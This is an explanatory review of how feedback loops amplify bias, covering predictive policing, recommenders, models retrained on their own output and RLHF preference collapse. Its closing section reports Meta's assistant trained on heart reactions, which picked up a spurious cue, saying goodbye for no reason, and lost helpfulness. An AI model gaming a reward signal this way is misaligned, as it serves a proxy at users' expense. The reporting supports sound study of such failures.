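If an officer patrols area A on 90% of days and area B on 10%, equal crime rates will produce nine patrol records from A for every one from B. Ensign and colleagues correct for this by randomly discarding each area's records at a rate equal to the share of days spent there. Discarding 90% of the nine records from A and 10% of the one from B leaves an average of 0.9 from each, which matches the equal crime rates. The correction applies only to crimes that patrols discover, because crimes reported to the police don't depend on where the officer went.

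A force can also keep every record and give it a weight:

weight = 1 ÷ probability of a patrol in that area

A's nine records then count as 10, and so does B's single record. Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, published in 1952 for samples in which some people are more likely to be chosen than others. Reweighting ratings from users who seldom respond follows the same logic, but there the probabilities have to be guessed. A police force that assigns patrols by a known rule can calculate them exactly.

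Ensign and colleagues tested the discarding method on PredPol's algorithm without changing the algorithm. They simulated a year of patrols in two areas 300 times, retraining the algorithm each day on the previous 180 days of records. Without the method, the predicted shares varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct figure, even when the data included many reports. With it, predictions were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct share. This is unusually direct evidence that a remedy can limit bias through hundreds of updates, although only in a simulation with two areas and known crime rates.

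The method also works only if every area has some chance of a patrol. In the simulation, a weighted coin toss decided where the officer went. PredPol recommended the boxes with the highest predicted risk, so a box just below the cut-off had no chance of selection, and weighting can't make up for the missing records. A force that wanted to use the correction would have to assign some patrols at random. A single crime found in an area with a 1% chance of a patrol would also count as 100 crimes, which could distort the forecast.

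### What happened in real police departments

The urn model assumes that patrols discover crime without preventing it. The simulations also need a true crime rate for comparison, which real police departments don't know. Field studies avoid these assumptions, but most measure something narrower than the full feedback loop.

The best-known test took place in Los Angeles between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, officers in three police divisions received a map of 20 boxes to patrol when they had time. The map came from either the algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random, and officers did not know which. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on the two kinds of day and found no significant difference in their racial make-up. In the Southwest division, for example, Black people made up 67.3% of those arrested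 on algorithm days and 66.4% on analyst days.

Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days, from 102 to 208 in Southwest. Reported crimes in the boxes also doubled there, so arrests per crime hardly changed. In the Foothill division, arrests per crime fell.

This is good evidence that, over a few months, the algorithm did not make arrests more racially skewed than the analysts' maps did. It does not show that either was fair, and Brantingham and colleagues say they cannot tell whether arrests were biased to begin with. The algorithm used burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which victims usually report, so its data depended less on where police patrolled than drug-arrest data would have. The experiment was also badly suited to detecting a slow feedback loop, because the algorithm and the analysts alternated within the same divisions, and any distortion that built up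 in the crime records would have affected both. According to The Markup (2021), a news outlet that investigates technology, PredPol's founders carried out the study.

Mohler, Raje and other researchers linked to PredPol acknowledge in *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing* that the algorithm can amplify biased arrests. According to The Markup, they estimated that in Indianapolis the software would have exposed Latino residents to two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents to 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. They proposed a version that reduced the disparity but was somewhat less accurate. PredPol's chief executive told The Markup that the company had not adopted it because it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

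The Markup and the technology site Gizmodo then obtained predictions that PredPol had left unsecured online and analysed 5.9 million of them from 38 US cities and counties. The software most heavily targeted areas with more Black and Latino residents. In 20 of the 38 places, most white residents lived in areas that received fewer predictions than the median or none at all. The same was true of Black residents in only four places and of Latino residents in seven. These figures show who would have been exposed to extra patrols, but without a measure of true crime, they don't show how much of the disparity came from biased records and how much from real differences in crime.

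A loop can develop only if predictions also lead to new records. In the 11 departments that supplied arrest data, The Markup found that arrest rates in a predicted area were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime there that day. That counts against a strong loop through arrests, but it may only mean that officers ignored the predictions. Almost every department refused to release data on how officers responded.

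*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) measured the effect of sending PredPol boxes to officers. In November 2019, a US jurisdiction with more than a million people changed the types of crime its PredPol maps were based on. The software kept calculating the old boxes but no longer sent them to officers, so Jabri could compare similar boxes with and without instructions to patrol. Where officers received the boxes, serious property and violent crime was about 30% lower. Calls about gunshots rose by 0.5 to 0.6 per 1,000 boxes, slightly more than the average number of such calls in PredPol boxes.

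The software used both kinds of record as inputs, so both results affect the loop. Extra calls about gunshots would raise a box's predicted risk, as in the urn model, while fewer burglaries and robberies would lower it and send patrols elsewhere. The fall in serious crime was about five times as large as the rise in calls, which suggests that patrols reduced the total number of records in this jurisdiction. Whether patrols raise or lower a box's predicted risk therefore depends on which records the department uses. Drug possession and traffic offences are riskier inputs than burglary because police find them mainly by looking for them.

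Racial disparities in arrests still grew. Arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell in the boxes officers were told to patrol, but arrests of Black people did not fall in proportion. The evidence for this was clearer when Jabri included the neighbouring boxes. Jabri also found weaker evidence that traffic arrests of Black people rose. These effects could come from how officers behave inside a box, so correcting the crime data would not necessarily remove them.

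Without prediction software, departments would still use crime records to choose where to patrol. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol's algorithm with hot spots policing, which sends officers where recorded crime is densest. The study simulated 300 days in Baltimore under eight combinations of officer numbers, crime types and reporting. Hot spots policing also produced feedback loops. PredPol was the most accurate method on average in seven of the eight settings, and had the smallest racial gap in police presence in five.

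Semsar and colleagues conclude that PredPol nevertheless amplified bias faster and could do worse over a longer period. Their own measures are mixed, because in most settings the racial gap in police presence changed fastest under a hot spots method that used only a month of data. In some settings, the feedback loop sent extra patrols to white neighbourhoods, unlike in Oakland. The simulation treated Baltimore's recorded crimes as the true total, so it could not detect bias already in those records.

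Together, the field studies give little support for a runaway loop in systems that rely on victims' reports of burglary and theft. They do not test the case that worried Lum and Isaac, in which police train a model on crimes they discover themselves.

### Recommenders and the items nobody sees

A recommender also collects data only on the items it shows, although users can partly correct this by searching for things themselves. Items that are shown more often collect more clicks, which lead the system to show them again. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) reports that, in simulations, this loop generally favours already popular items.

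Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, asked whether this affects some users more than others. They used about a million film ratings from 4,331 men and 1,709 women on MovieLens, a film recommendation site. Women supplied about a quarter of the ratings. In each of 20 rounds, the researchers trained a recommender, produced a list of recommendations for every user, simulated which films people would choose and how they would rate them, and added the results to the data. They ran the simulation with three algorithms.

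Their equation for one round shows how popularity builds up:

rise in average popularity = *K* × *θ* ÷ (*D* + *K*)

*D* is the number of ratings already in the data, *K* is the number added, and *θ* is how much more popular the recommended films are than the films in the data. Suppose a dataset of 1,000,000 ratings gains 6,000 more, and the recommended films have on average 500 more ratings each. The average popularity then rises by about 3 ratings in that round, and the next recommender starts from this higher average.

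With all three algorithms, recommendations became more concentrated on popular films. The recorded tastes of men and women, measured by the mix of genres in their histories, became much more alike. Women's histories moved towards the initial average of all users, which men dominated, and ended up further from where they started than men's did. Mansoury and colleagues conclude that the loop affects the minority group more.

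Two features of the simulation probably exaggerate this result. Simulated users chose films based only on their position in the list, so women could not correct the system by skipping films that did not suit them. Women also started with shorter histories, averaging 144 ratings to men's 174, and adding the same number of films changes a shorter history more. Part of the difference may therefore come from women having rated fewer films rather than from their being a minority. The study also measures the tastes the system records, which may differ from what people really like.

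### What deliberate exploration costs and gains

Exploration means sometimes choosing an option the model does not rate highest, to learn about it. In the urn model, an officer who picked an area at random each day would eventually learn the true crime rates. A recommender can explore by reserving a few places for items with little data, and a lender by approving some applicants it would normally reject.

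In *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms*, Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied platforms whose users also make the content. Recommending only what seemed most relevant, with little exploration, increased users' short-term satisfaction but reduced the variety of what creators produced. More exploration slightly reduced satisfaction and led creators to produce more.

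Google researchers also tested exploration live, on a platform that serves billions of users. *Values of Exploration in Recommender Systems* reports benefits for users' long-term experience and measures the effects on accuracy, diversity, novelty and serendipity (pleasant surprise). None of these measures compares groups of users. More varied recommendations could help users with minority tastes, but a platform would have to compare groups to find out.

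A short experiment can easily undervalue exploration. Users see the weaker recommendations immediately, but the benefit comes later, when the new data improves the model. If the company trains one model on everyone's data, that improvement also reaches users who never saw the exploratory items, so it won't show up when they are compared with users who did.

The lender that wrongly expected 70% repayment from group B could explore fairly cheaply by lending to 200 randomly chosen applicants from the group. If 90% repaid, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, easily enough to show that 70% was wrong. If the original estimate was right, about 60 of the 200 would default, 20 more than at the lender's usual minimum repayment rate of 80%. The defaults would cost the lender money and damage the borrowers' credit records. In policing, exploration would mean sending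 officers to places where the forecast gives no reason to send them.

The lender would also have to choose all 200 applicants from group B. If it sampled from everyone it rejected, and group B made up 5% of them, only about 10 of the 200 loans would go to group B. That is too few to tell a 70% repayment rate from a 90% one.

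## When the model's own answers come back as training data

In the cases so far, people or events supplied the answers that a model learned from, and the model only influenced which answers its developers collected. Sometimes the model supplies the answers itself. A photo service suggests a tag and the user accepts it, an email program suggests a reply and the user sends it, or someone publishes a draft that a writing tool produced. If developers later train on those tags, replies and drafts, the next model learns partly from the previous model's output.

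### Why always picking the likeliest answer causes trouble

Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, explain the risk with photographs of women who work in healthcare. Two thirds of the pictures are labeled "nurse", and nothing in them shows whether a woman is a doctor or a nurse. A classifier that always picks the most likely label will therefore choose "nurse" every time. If the company adds as many new pictures labeled this way as it already had, the share labeled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%.

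A model can instead sample, choosing labels at random in the proportions it has learned. It then labels about two thirds of the new pictures "nurse" and one third "doctor", so the ratio in the data stays the same. But sampling is right for only 56% of the pictures (⅔ × ⅔ + ⅓ × ⅓), while choosing "nurse" every time is right for 67%. Sampling also leaves any existing bias in place. If the people who tagged the first pictures mistook some doctors for nurses, the model will reproduce that error.

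### A limit on how far the bias can grow

Taori and Hashimoto describe a company that starts with human-labelled data. In every round it adds *m* examples labelled by people and *k* examples labelled by the current model, then trains a new model on everything collected so far. Suppose that a single training run never moves the bias statistic by more than *δ* from its value in the training data. They prove that, however many rounds follow, the expected distance between the model's bias and the bias in the original human labels is at most

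*δ* × (*m* + *k*) ÷ *m*

The limit comes from a balance between two forces. Suppose the training data has drifted by *d* from the human labels. A model trained on it can be off by as much as *d* + *δ*, and it labels a share *k*/(*m* + *k*) of the next batch. People label the rest, without any drift. The drift stops growing once the new batch is no more biased than the data it joins:

*d* = (*d* + *δ*) × *k* ÷ (*m* + *k*)

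The solution is *d* = *δk*/*m*. The final model can add one more *δ*, which gives the limit above.

How far the bias can grow therefore depends heavily on the share of new labels that people supply. If they supply 80%, the bias can grow to at most 1.25*δ*. The limit is 2*δ* if they supply 50%, 5*δ* if they supply 20%, and 20*δ* if they supply 5%. If they supply none, there is no limit.

The value of *δ* has to hold for every possible way of labelling the same kind of input, whereas BiasAmp measures what one training run did to one dataset. Taori and Hashimoto call this condition uniform faithfulness, though their preprint (2022) called it consistent calibration. Nobody can test every possible labelling, so they estimated *δ* from the first model alone, and the true value may be higher. The proof also assumes that *δ* does not rise as the dataset grows, and that the inputs and the way people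 label them stay the same over time.

### Three experiments

The first experiment used small artificial pictures of animals and vehicles, half of them dogs. The researchers began with 50,000 labelled pictures and added 5,000 per round for about 90 rounds. The share of pictures that the model labelled as dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Accuracy improved in both cases because the dataset kept growing, so a company that tracked only accuracy would have missed the small increase in bias.

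The bias stayed small even though this classifier always picked the most likely label. Taori and Hashimoto argue that this is because a classifier trained until it fits its data almost perfectly tends to behave like a sampler, assigning labels in roughly the same proportions as in the training data even where it can't tell two classes apart. This conjecture comes from earlier research, and it did not hold in the next experiment.

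That experiment used imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled by activity and by who is doing it. Taori and Hashimoto selected activities that skew towards women, and 70% of the human labels for these were female. The first model, trained only on human labels, already labelled 90% as female. After 16 rounds of feedback, the figure was 97% when the model supplied 80% of new labels and 95% when it supplied half.

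The estimate of *δ* here is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. With 80% model labels, the limit on growth is 5 × 0.2, or 100 percentage points, which would let the female share rise from 70% to 170%. With 50% model labels, the limit is 2 × 0.2, or 40 points, which would let it rise to 110%. A share can't exceed 100% anyway, so neither limit restricts how far it can rise. People would have to supply more than two thirds of the new labels for the bound to keep the share below 100%.

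Most of the bias came from the first training run, which added 20 points, while 16 rounds of feedback added only 5 to 7 more. Raising the share of human labels from 20% to 50% made a difference of just 2 points. For activities that skew towards men, the loop moved the female share in the opposite direction, from 31% in the human labels to below 10% in the model's. An average over all activities could hide both changes, because they would partly cancel out.

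The third experiment used GPT-2 small, an early language model, to complete sentences from the web. The researchers compared two ways of choosing words. Nucleus sampling draws each word at random from the most probable candidates, while beam search looks for the most probable continuation as a whole. The model supplied 80% of the new text in each round.

Toxicity did not increase with either method. In the human text, 23% of completions were toxic. The first model's rate was 14.5%, which stayed the same under sampling and fell to 11.5% under beam search. Repetition, which the researchers measured by counting stray quotation marks, increased with both methods. The human text averaged 0.1 stray marks per completion. Under sampling the average rose only from 0.4 to 0.6, but under beam search it rose from 2.5 to 5.7.

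The beam search result exceeded a stricter version of the bound, one that starts at *δ* and rises each round towards the long-run limit. Taori and Hashimoto had expected this could happen, because beam search doesn't sample or behave like a sampler. A company therefore can't treat the bound as a safety guarantee if it has measured *δ* only once. Of the three experiments, only the one on gender labels involves groups of people, and it counts labels but doesn't measure whether the model made more errors for women or for men.

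### Chains of models with no fresh human labels

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, give an example of such a loop from before machine learning. US housing maps from the 1930s reflected discrimination, particularly against Black and Jewish communities. Governments and banks probably used the maps to decide which neighbourhoods should get loans and support. This limited Black home ownership and deepened the segregation that the maps had recorded.

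They then tested the extreme case, in which each classifier learns only from labels produced by the previous one. They used two datasets of digits, one handwritten and one photographed, in which the digit's colour represented a demographic group. Accuracy fell by 10% to 15% over 40 generations of classifiers. On the photographed digits, the gap in error rates between groups also widened by about 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1.

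In another test, image generators also learned from pictures made by earlier generators. With a dataset of celebrity faces, the smaller gender group eventually disappeared from the generated pictures. That case is unusually severe, since even the first generator copied the original dataset poorly. Using real pictures for half of the training data slowed the decline.

Wyllie and colleagues also tried filling each training batch with equal numbers from every combination of group and label. This reduced unfairness in most of their datasets, but it did not help with a dataset of faces from seven racial groups, because the generator produced too few usable examples of anyone who wasn't white.

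The study also shows how a company could miss the problem. When the researchers tested each classifier against labels from its predecessor, it appeared to have nearly 100% accuracy and no gap in error rates. The damage was visible only on test data with the original labels.

### A language model trained on its own biographies

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on short professional biographies. They first trained it on 27,752 biographies written by people, spread evenly over 28 professions. In each of five further rounds, they had the model write a new set of biographies and then trained it on that set.

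In one version of the experiment, the model received the first 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a real biography and completed it, so the model wrote about half of the text. This resembles what happens when a person starts a draft and accepts the model's ending. In the other version, the model received three real biographies as examples and wrote a whole new one.

After each round, the researchers gave the model real biographies and had it choose between two professions, such as nurse and physician. They measured bias mainly by the gap between how often it chose correctly for men and for women, combined across professions. They also used two tests of gender stereotypes (SoFA and CrowS-Pairs) and a multiple-choice test of general knowledge (MMLU). As a control, they trained the model repeatedly on the human biographies alone.

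| Measure | Human text, first round | Completed biographies, after five rounds | Whole biographies, after five rounds | Control, human text only, fifth round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between men and women (points) | 13.2 | 19.4 | 13.5 | 12.6 |
| SoFA bias score | 0.51 | 1.02 | 0.71 | not reported |
| CrowS-Pairs, stereotyped sentence preferred | 57.8% | 55.6% | 58.8% | not reported |
| Correct profession | 80.1% | 77.4% | 71.7% | 74.3% |
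| MMLU | 42.1% | 32.1% | 24.6% | 34.6% |

With completed biographies, the gap grew by about half. Male nurses did especially badly. At first the model recognised them 9 points less often than female nurses, and after five rounds it recognised them 43 points less often. The gap for attorneys, which favoured men, grew from 21 points to 49.

In the control, where the model trained only on human text, general knowledge still fell, so much of that decline came from the repeated training. The gap between men and women stayed between 11 and 13 points, which suggests that the model's own text caused the gap to grow in the main experiment.

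With whole biographies, the gap peaked at 18.8 points in the second round and then shrank. By then the model was also choosing the right profession less often, and its MMLU score had fallen to about the level of guessing, so it had not become fairer in any useful sense. CrowS-Pairs scores did not rise steadily in either version. The published tables give no margins of error, and the gap sometimes moved by more than 4 points between rounds, so its exact size is uncertain.

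Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias can grow before a model shows other signs of decline. In the first round of completed biographies, the gap rose to 15.8 points while the MMLU score barely changed, which supports their claim. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, improved in every round, but the researchers measured it on the text the model had just trained on, and a model can easily predict text it wrote itself.

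Restarting from the original model each round did not prevent the problem. The gap still ended at about 18 points when the model completed biographies and 19 when it wrote whole ones. The new training text passed on the bias even though changes to the weights did not accumulate between rounds.

### When the bias shrinks or levels off

Training on generated data does not always amplify bias. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*, mixed real pictures with generated ones and trained several kinds of image classifier over up to ten generations. Whether bias grew or shrank depended on the dataset and the classifier. On coloured digits, starting with biased data did not make the bias grow much faster. On everyday objects, the gaps between subgroups narrowed on two measures for every classifier trained from scratch, but several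 classifiers pretrained on other pictures got worse.

These subgroups were colours and types of object, so the results provide little direct evidence about demographic groups. They do show why it matters to check overall accuracy when a gap shrinks. One of the object classifiers lost up to 20% of its accuracy over the ten generations, and poor generated data can narrow a gap by making results worse for everyone.

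Bias can also drift without retraining. Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, had the language model Gemma-2-2b write new instructions based on old ones for three generations. They measured bias by how close the meaning of each instruction was to typically male or female examples. Bias rose from 0.080 to 0.109 when the starting data had little of it, and fell from 0.273 to 0.203 when the starting data had a lot. They suggest that the text drifts towards the model's own level of bias. If so, cleaning the starting data would help only for a while.

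The evidence for a fixed level is weak, though. On a simpler measure, which counted stereotyped pairings of pronouns and jobs, the score for the low-bias text rose from 0.200 to 0.342, and the score for the high-bias text hardly changed.

Kattamuri and colleagues also tried adding a gender-swapped version of each prompt, such as "male nurse" alongside "female nurse". This reduced the average bias of a classifier trained on the text from 0.207 to 0.018. Filtering out the most stereotyped instructions reduced the average only to 0.192, and nearly doubled the bias in one case. The swapping result is promising but needs a better test, because without any remedy, the text that started with the most bias got the lowest bias score on the classifier measure.

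### What the remedies can do

Fresh human labels are the best-supported control. They reduced the growth in Taori and Hashimoto's experiments on dogs and gender, and real data slowed the decline in Wyllie and colleagues' chains. But fresh labels can't make up for a large *δ*. In the gender experiment, a company would have gained far more by fixing the 20-point error in the first model than by buying extra labels later. The labels also have to be independent, because someone who sees the suggested tag before choosing one may just accept it.

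Sampling is an easy option for generated text, where it kept repetition close to its starting level. It suits classifiers less well, because a user wants the best guess about a picture rather than a random draw. Taori and Hashimoto tried to get the same stability by overtraining the beam search model on its data. This reduced the final number of quotation marks from 5.7 to 0.8, but the text became less coherent, and the share of five-word sequences that also appeared in the training data rose from 11% to 25%.

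They also tested an older remedy, dropping the outputs the model is least confident about. Dropping 5% or 10% did little. Dropping 20% or more controlled the repetition but not the drift in toxicity, so a remedy for one bias statistic can fail to control another.

The third remedy is to mark the model's output. According to Taori and Hashimoto, Google researchers watermarked their translation system's output because they worried about training on it later. A company that trains on data from its own product can instead record each suggestion as the model makes it, which is easier.

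Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, shows why that record matters. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2022) describes a part of Alexa that rewrites requests Alexa is likely to get wrong. For example, it might learn to turn the misheard "play theme" into "play team by Lorde". The customer is satisfied, but if the data leaves out the rewrite, the original request appears to have worked. The system stops rewriting it, customers start to complain, and the cycle begins again.

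Treating every rewrite as if the customer had said it causes the opposite error. If Alexa wrongly turns "play la da dee" into "play lady", the failure counts against a request that was fine. Ponnusamy and colleagues recorded which requests were rewrites and weighted each one by how well it had worked. This improved the system's choice of rewrites and reduced failures by up to 31%. They did not compare groups of customers, so the study shows that marking outputs can stabilise a real feedback loop, but not that it reduces disparities between groups.

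After marking the model's outputs, the company still has to decide what to do with them. If it deleted every accepted suggestion, it would keep only the cases in which users ignored or rejected the model's suggestions. Those users and cases may be unusual, so the remaining data could be biased too.

### When users edit or approve the output

Taori and Hashimoto assume that every model label goes into the training data unchanged, and they list this as a limitation. Real users fix some mistakes and post only the outputs they like. None of the experiments on demographic bias includes users who do this.

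The same mathematics gives a rough idea of how much editing could help. Suppose the model labels 300 ambiguous pictures "nurse", and 100 of them show doctors. If users fix 80% of the wrong tags, the share labelled "nurse" falls from 100% to 73%, close to the true 67%, but if they fix 20%, it falls only to 93%. Fixing a random share *c* of all errors has the same effect as having people label that share of the pictures from scratch. Even with no other human labels, the limit on growth would be *δ* ÷ *c*, which is 1.25*δ* when users fix 80% of errors and 5*δ* when they fix 20%.

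This works only if users are equally likely to fix every kind of error. Suppose they fix 90% of the wrong tags on pictures of men but 10% of those on pictures of women, and that the two groups have equal numbers of errors. The overall rate is 50%, which suggests a limit of 2*δ*, but the limit for the pictures of women is 10*δ*.

Users' approval is also weak evidence that an answer is unbiased, because people can adopt a model's bias, as participants did in the hiring experiments. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* reports that many biases seem to be increasing with each new generation of language models. This is consistent with a feedback loop that runs through users' decisions, but developers change many other things between generations, so the trend does not show that feedback is the cause.

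A company's logs show how many suggestions users changed, but not how many errors they left in place. To estimate *c*, the company would have to take a random sample of suggestions, including accepted ones, and have people label the same items without seeing what the model suggested.

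## How optimising for ratings magnifies majority tastes and accidental cues

The company uses thumbs-up ratings to estimate what people like, then trains the model to produce more of it, whereas it simply adds accepted tags and drafts to the next training set. Training on ratings can turn a mild preference among raters into something the model does almost every time. It can also teach the model habits that merely tend to accompany good ratings, such as saying goodbye.

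### How 60% of raters can decide 98% of answers

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A company collects ratings, often by asking people which of two answers is better. It trains a reward model to predict their choices, then adjusts the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. It then releases the new version and uses people's reactions as the next ratings.

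The reward model gives every answer a number. In the standard Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two rewards determines how many raters should prefer each answer:

share who prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

If 60% of raters prefer A, the gap is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41.

A reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those that people rated, so the company also penalises the chatbot for moving far from its starting point. A number called β sets the size of the penalty. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, give the standard formula for the model that best balances reward against penalty:

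new probability of an answer = starting probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ *Z*

*Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model writes half its answers in style A and half in style B. With β = 1, the formula multiplies the odds of style A by 1.5, and the model uses it 60% of the time, as often as raters prefer it. With β = 0.1, it multiplies the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the model uses style A 98% of the time.

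Cautious updates can add up to the same result. If each new version becomes the starting point for the next, the share at β = 1 rises to 60% after one round, 69% after two, 77% after three and 98% after ten. If the company measured the penalty from the original model every time, the share would stay at 60%.

The effect on each group depends on who makes up the 60%. Suppose 80% of users belong to a majority group in which 70% prefer style A, and the other 20% belong to a minority group in which 20% prefer it. Overall, 60% of users prefer style A. The table shows how often people in each group get the style they prefer.

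| Training | Answers in style A | Majority group | Minority group | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| β = 1, one round | 60% | 54% | 44% | 52% |
| β = 1, two rounds | 69% | 58% | 38% | 54% |
| β = 1, three rounds | 77% | 61% | 34% | 55% |
| β = 0.1, one round | 98% | 69% | 21% | 60% |

The average improves in every row, so a company tracking only overall satisfaction would see steady progress. But the disparity grows from zero to 48 percentage points.

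The change is also hard to reverse, because raters usually compare answers that the model wrote. At the start, half of all pairs would contain one answer in each style. Once the model uses style A 98% of the time, fewer than 4% would, and people who prefer style B would rarely get to choose it.

Real training usually stops before it reaches the formula's optimum, and real answers differ in many ways at once. The example therefore shows the direction in which optimising for ratings shifts a model's answers, but not how large the shift will be in a particular product.

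### Why an accurate reward model is not enough

This happens even though the reward model in the example is perfect. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that the optimised chatbot will usually not match people's preferences, even if the reward model represents them exactly.

One reason is that the penalty for moving away from the starting model preserves that model's bias. If raters are evenly split between two styles but the model starts with style A in 80% of its answers, both styles earn equal rewards and the model keeps using A 80% of the time. The other reason is that a weak penalty lets the majority's preference dominate. With no penalty, a 51% preference is enough for the model to give the majority's answer every time, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse.

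One proposed fix replaces the penalty for departing from the starting model with a bonus for variety, equal to the negative logarithm of the answer's probability. A model that fully optimises this objective chooses each answer in proportion to e^reward. If the reward model prefers one of two answers with 60% probability, the chatbot gives that answer 60% of the time, whatever the starting model favoured. In tests on two language models, this method reduced the distance between the chatbot's answers and the reward model's preferences by 29% and 41%.

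Even if the chatbot matched the raters, the minority group in the table would still do 10 points worse than the majority, and a reward model trained on unrepresentative ratings would pass on their skew. Variety is also not always desirable. If 10% of raters prefer a wrong answer to a factual question, the chatbot should not give that answer 10% of the time.

### Experiments on opinions and names

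*From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a theoretical review from 2026, states that preference collapse most affects groups underrepresented in the ratings. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether training exaggerates an imbalance between groups' opinions.

The researchers chose survey questions on which two groups, divided by political party, education or religion, differed in their most common answer. They mixed the two groups' answers in eleven proportions, with one group's share ranging from 0% to 100%, and trained three language models on reworded versions of the questions. Every model was first trained to imitate the answers. Some were then trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Others were trained with group relative policy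 optimisation (GRPO), which rewards the better answers in a batch, or with both methods.

On questions covered in training, all five training routes produced answers more imbalanced than the data. On other questions, answers shifted in the same direction, but by less. Routes that ended with GRPO amplified the imbalance least. Plain imitation amplified it strongly, so optimising for preferences is not the only cause. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers matched the mix in the data much more closely.

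Liu and colleagues then tried to remove a preference after a model had acquired it. They started with versions of one model that favoured Democrats' or Republicans' answers to different degrees. A second round of imitation on roughly balanced data restored the balance. With DPO, balanced data left the models close to where they had started, and the most one-sided models needed data in which the opposite opinions were a clear majority. Some training sequences that included GRPO could not restore balance with any mix of data. If a company balances its ratings only after noticing a bias, that may therefore not be enough to remove it.

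This is direct evidence about which demographic group's opinions a model repeats, but it doesn't show that the model answers one group's questions less accurately. The researchers chose the mixes themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how unbalanced real user feedback is.

Ferrara and colleagues planted a different kind of bias by ending every answer with a signature whose first name suggested a gender and a race. They simulated 60 raters who, on average, favoured women's names and names associated with Black people. When two answers differed only in the name, the raters' votes favoured the Black-associated name about 67% of the time. The starting model used each kind of name about equally often. After DPO, it gave Black-associated names a probability of 99% and women's names a probability of 96%.

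The direction of this bias was arbitrary, and the same process would magnify a preference for white men's names. Because the raters were simulated, the experiment shows how training affects a known bias but doesn't measure how large that bias is among real people.

The researchers also used judgments by 227 real raters, who favoured longer answers and formatted answers about equally strongly. DPO made the smaller model's answers 96 tokens longer but hardly changed how often it used formatting. A company therefore has to measure the trained model to find out which of its raters' preferences training has amplified, because it can't tell from the ratings alone.

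### Whose opinions reward models match

A company may also start with a reward model that someone else trained. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) compared seven publicly available reward models with survey answers from 60 groups of people. For each of 493 questions, Yang had each model score every possible answer, converted the scores into percentages, and measured how close these came to each group's real answers.

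The reward models matched some groups consistently better than others. The groups they matched best included people from the American South, people with less formal education and people with incomes below $30,000. They matched some religious groups and people with more extreme political views less well. The seven models ranked the groups in similar orders, with an average correlation of 0.67. Their rankings were most similar for income groups (0.91) and almost uncorrelated for citizenship (0.05).

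These results don't fit the simple explanation that reward models favour the views of wealthy or highly educated people. The measure may explain part of the pattern, because a reward model that gave every answer a similar score would look well matched to any group whose members disagreed with each other, even if it had learned nothing about their views.

The choice of reward model also mattered more than the choice of group. In a second test, which used PRISM data on chatbot conversations, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.73 for one reward model to 0.93 for another, where 1 is a perfect match.

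Yang found less consistent results in tests of stereotypes. One reward model favoured stereotyped sentences for every type of group tested, while several showed little preference. All the models did worse on questions about disabled people than on questions about some other groups. Specifying which group a reward model should represent, for example by adding a short biography to the question, did not reliably improve its match with that group.

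Yang collected most of the data in 2024 and did not train chatbots with these reward models. The study therefore shows that reward models can carry group biases into the pipeline, but it does not show how much of that bias reaches users or whether newer reward models share it.

### Meta's experiment with Love reactions

The best evidence from live products concerns tone, flattery and language. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its assistant on Love reactions, the heart emoji users can attach to an answer. Only about 0.1% of answers received one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which answers would get a heart, using a million examples, a tenth of which had one.

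They then trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight given to this reward alongside the rewards for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned users to the versions and tested each version on at least a million prompts.

| Weight on Love reward | Change in Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
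| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to only 28 more hearts per 100,000 answers. The same version scored 16% lower on helpfulness, according to a separate reward model trained on paid annotators' judgments. Han and colleagues considered the middle version a better balance.

The assistant became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. It also learned an accidental cue. Users often gave a heart at the end of a conversation, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average answer to have one. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The version with the middle weight answered one greeting as if the conversation were ending. The version with the largest weight sometimes said goodbye for no reason, and did so after every message in one conversation where the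 user typed only gibberish.

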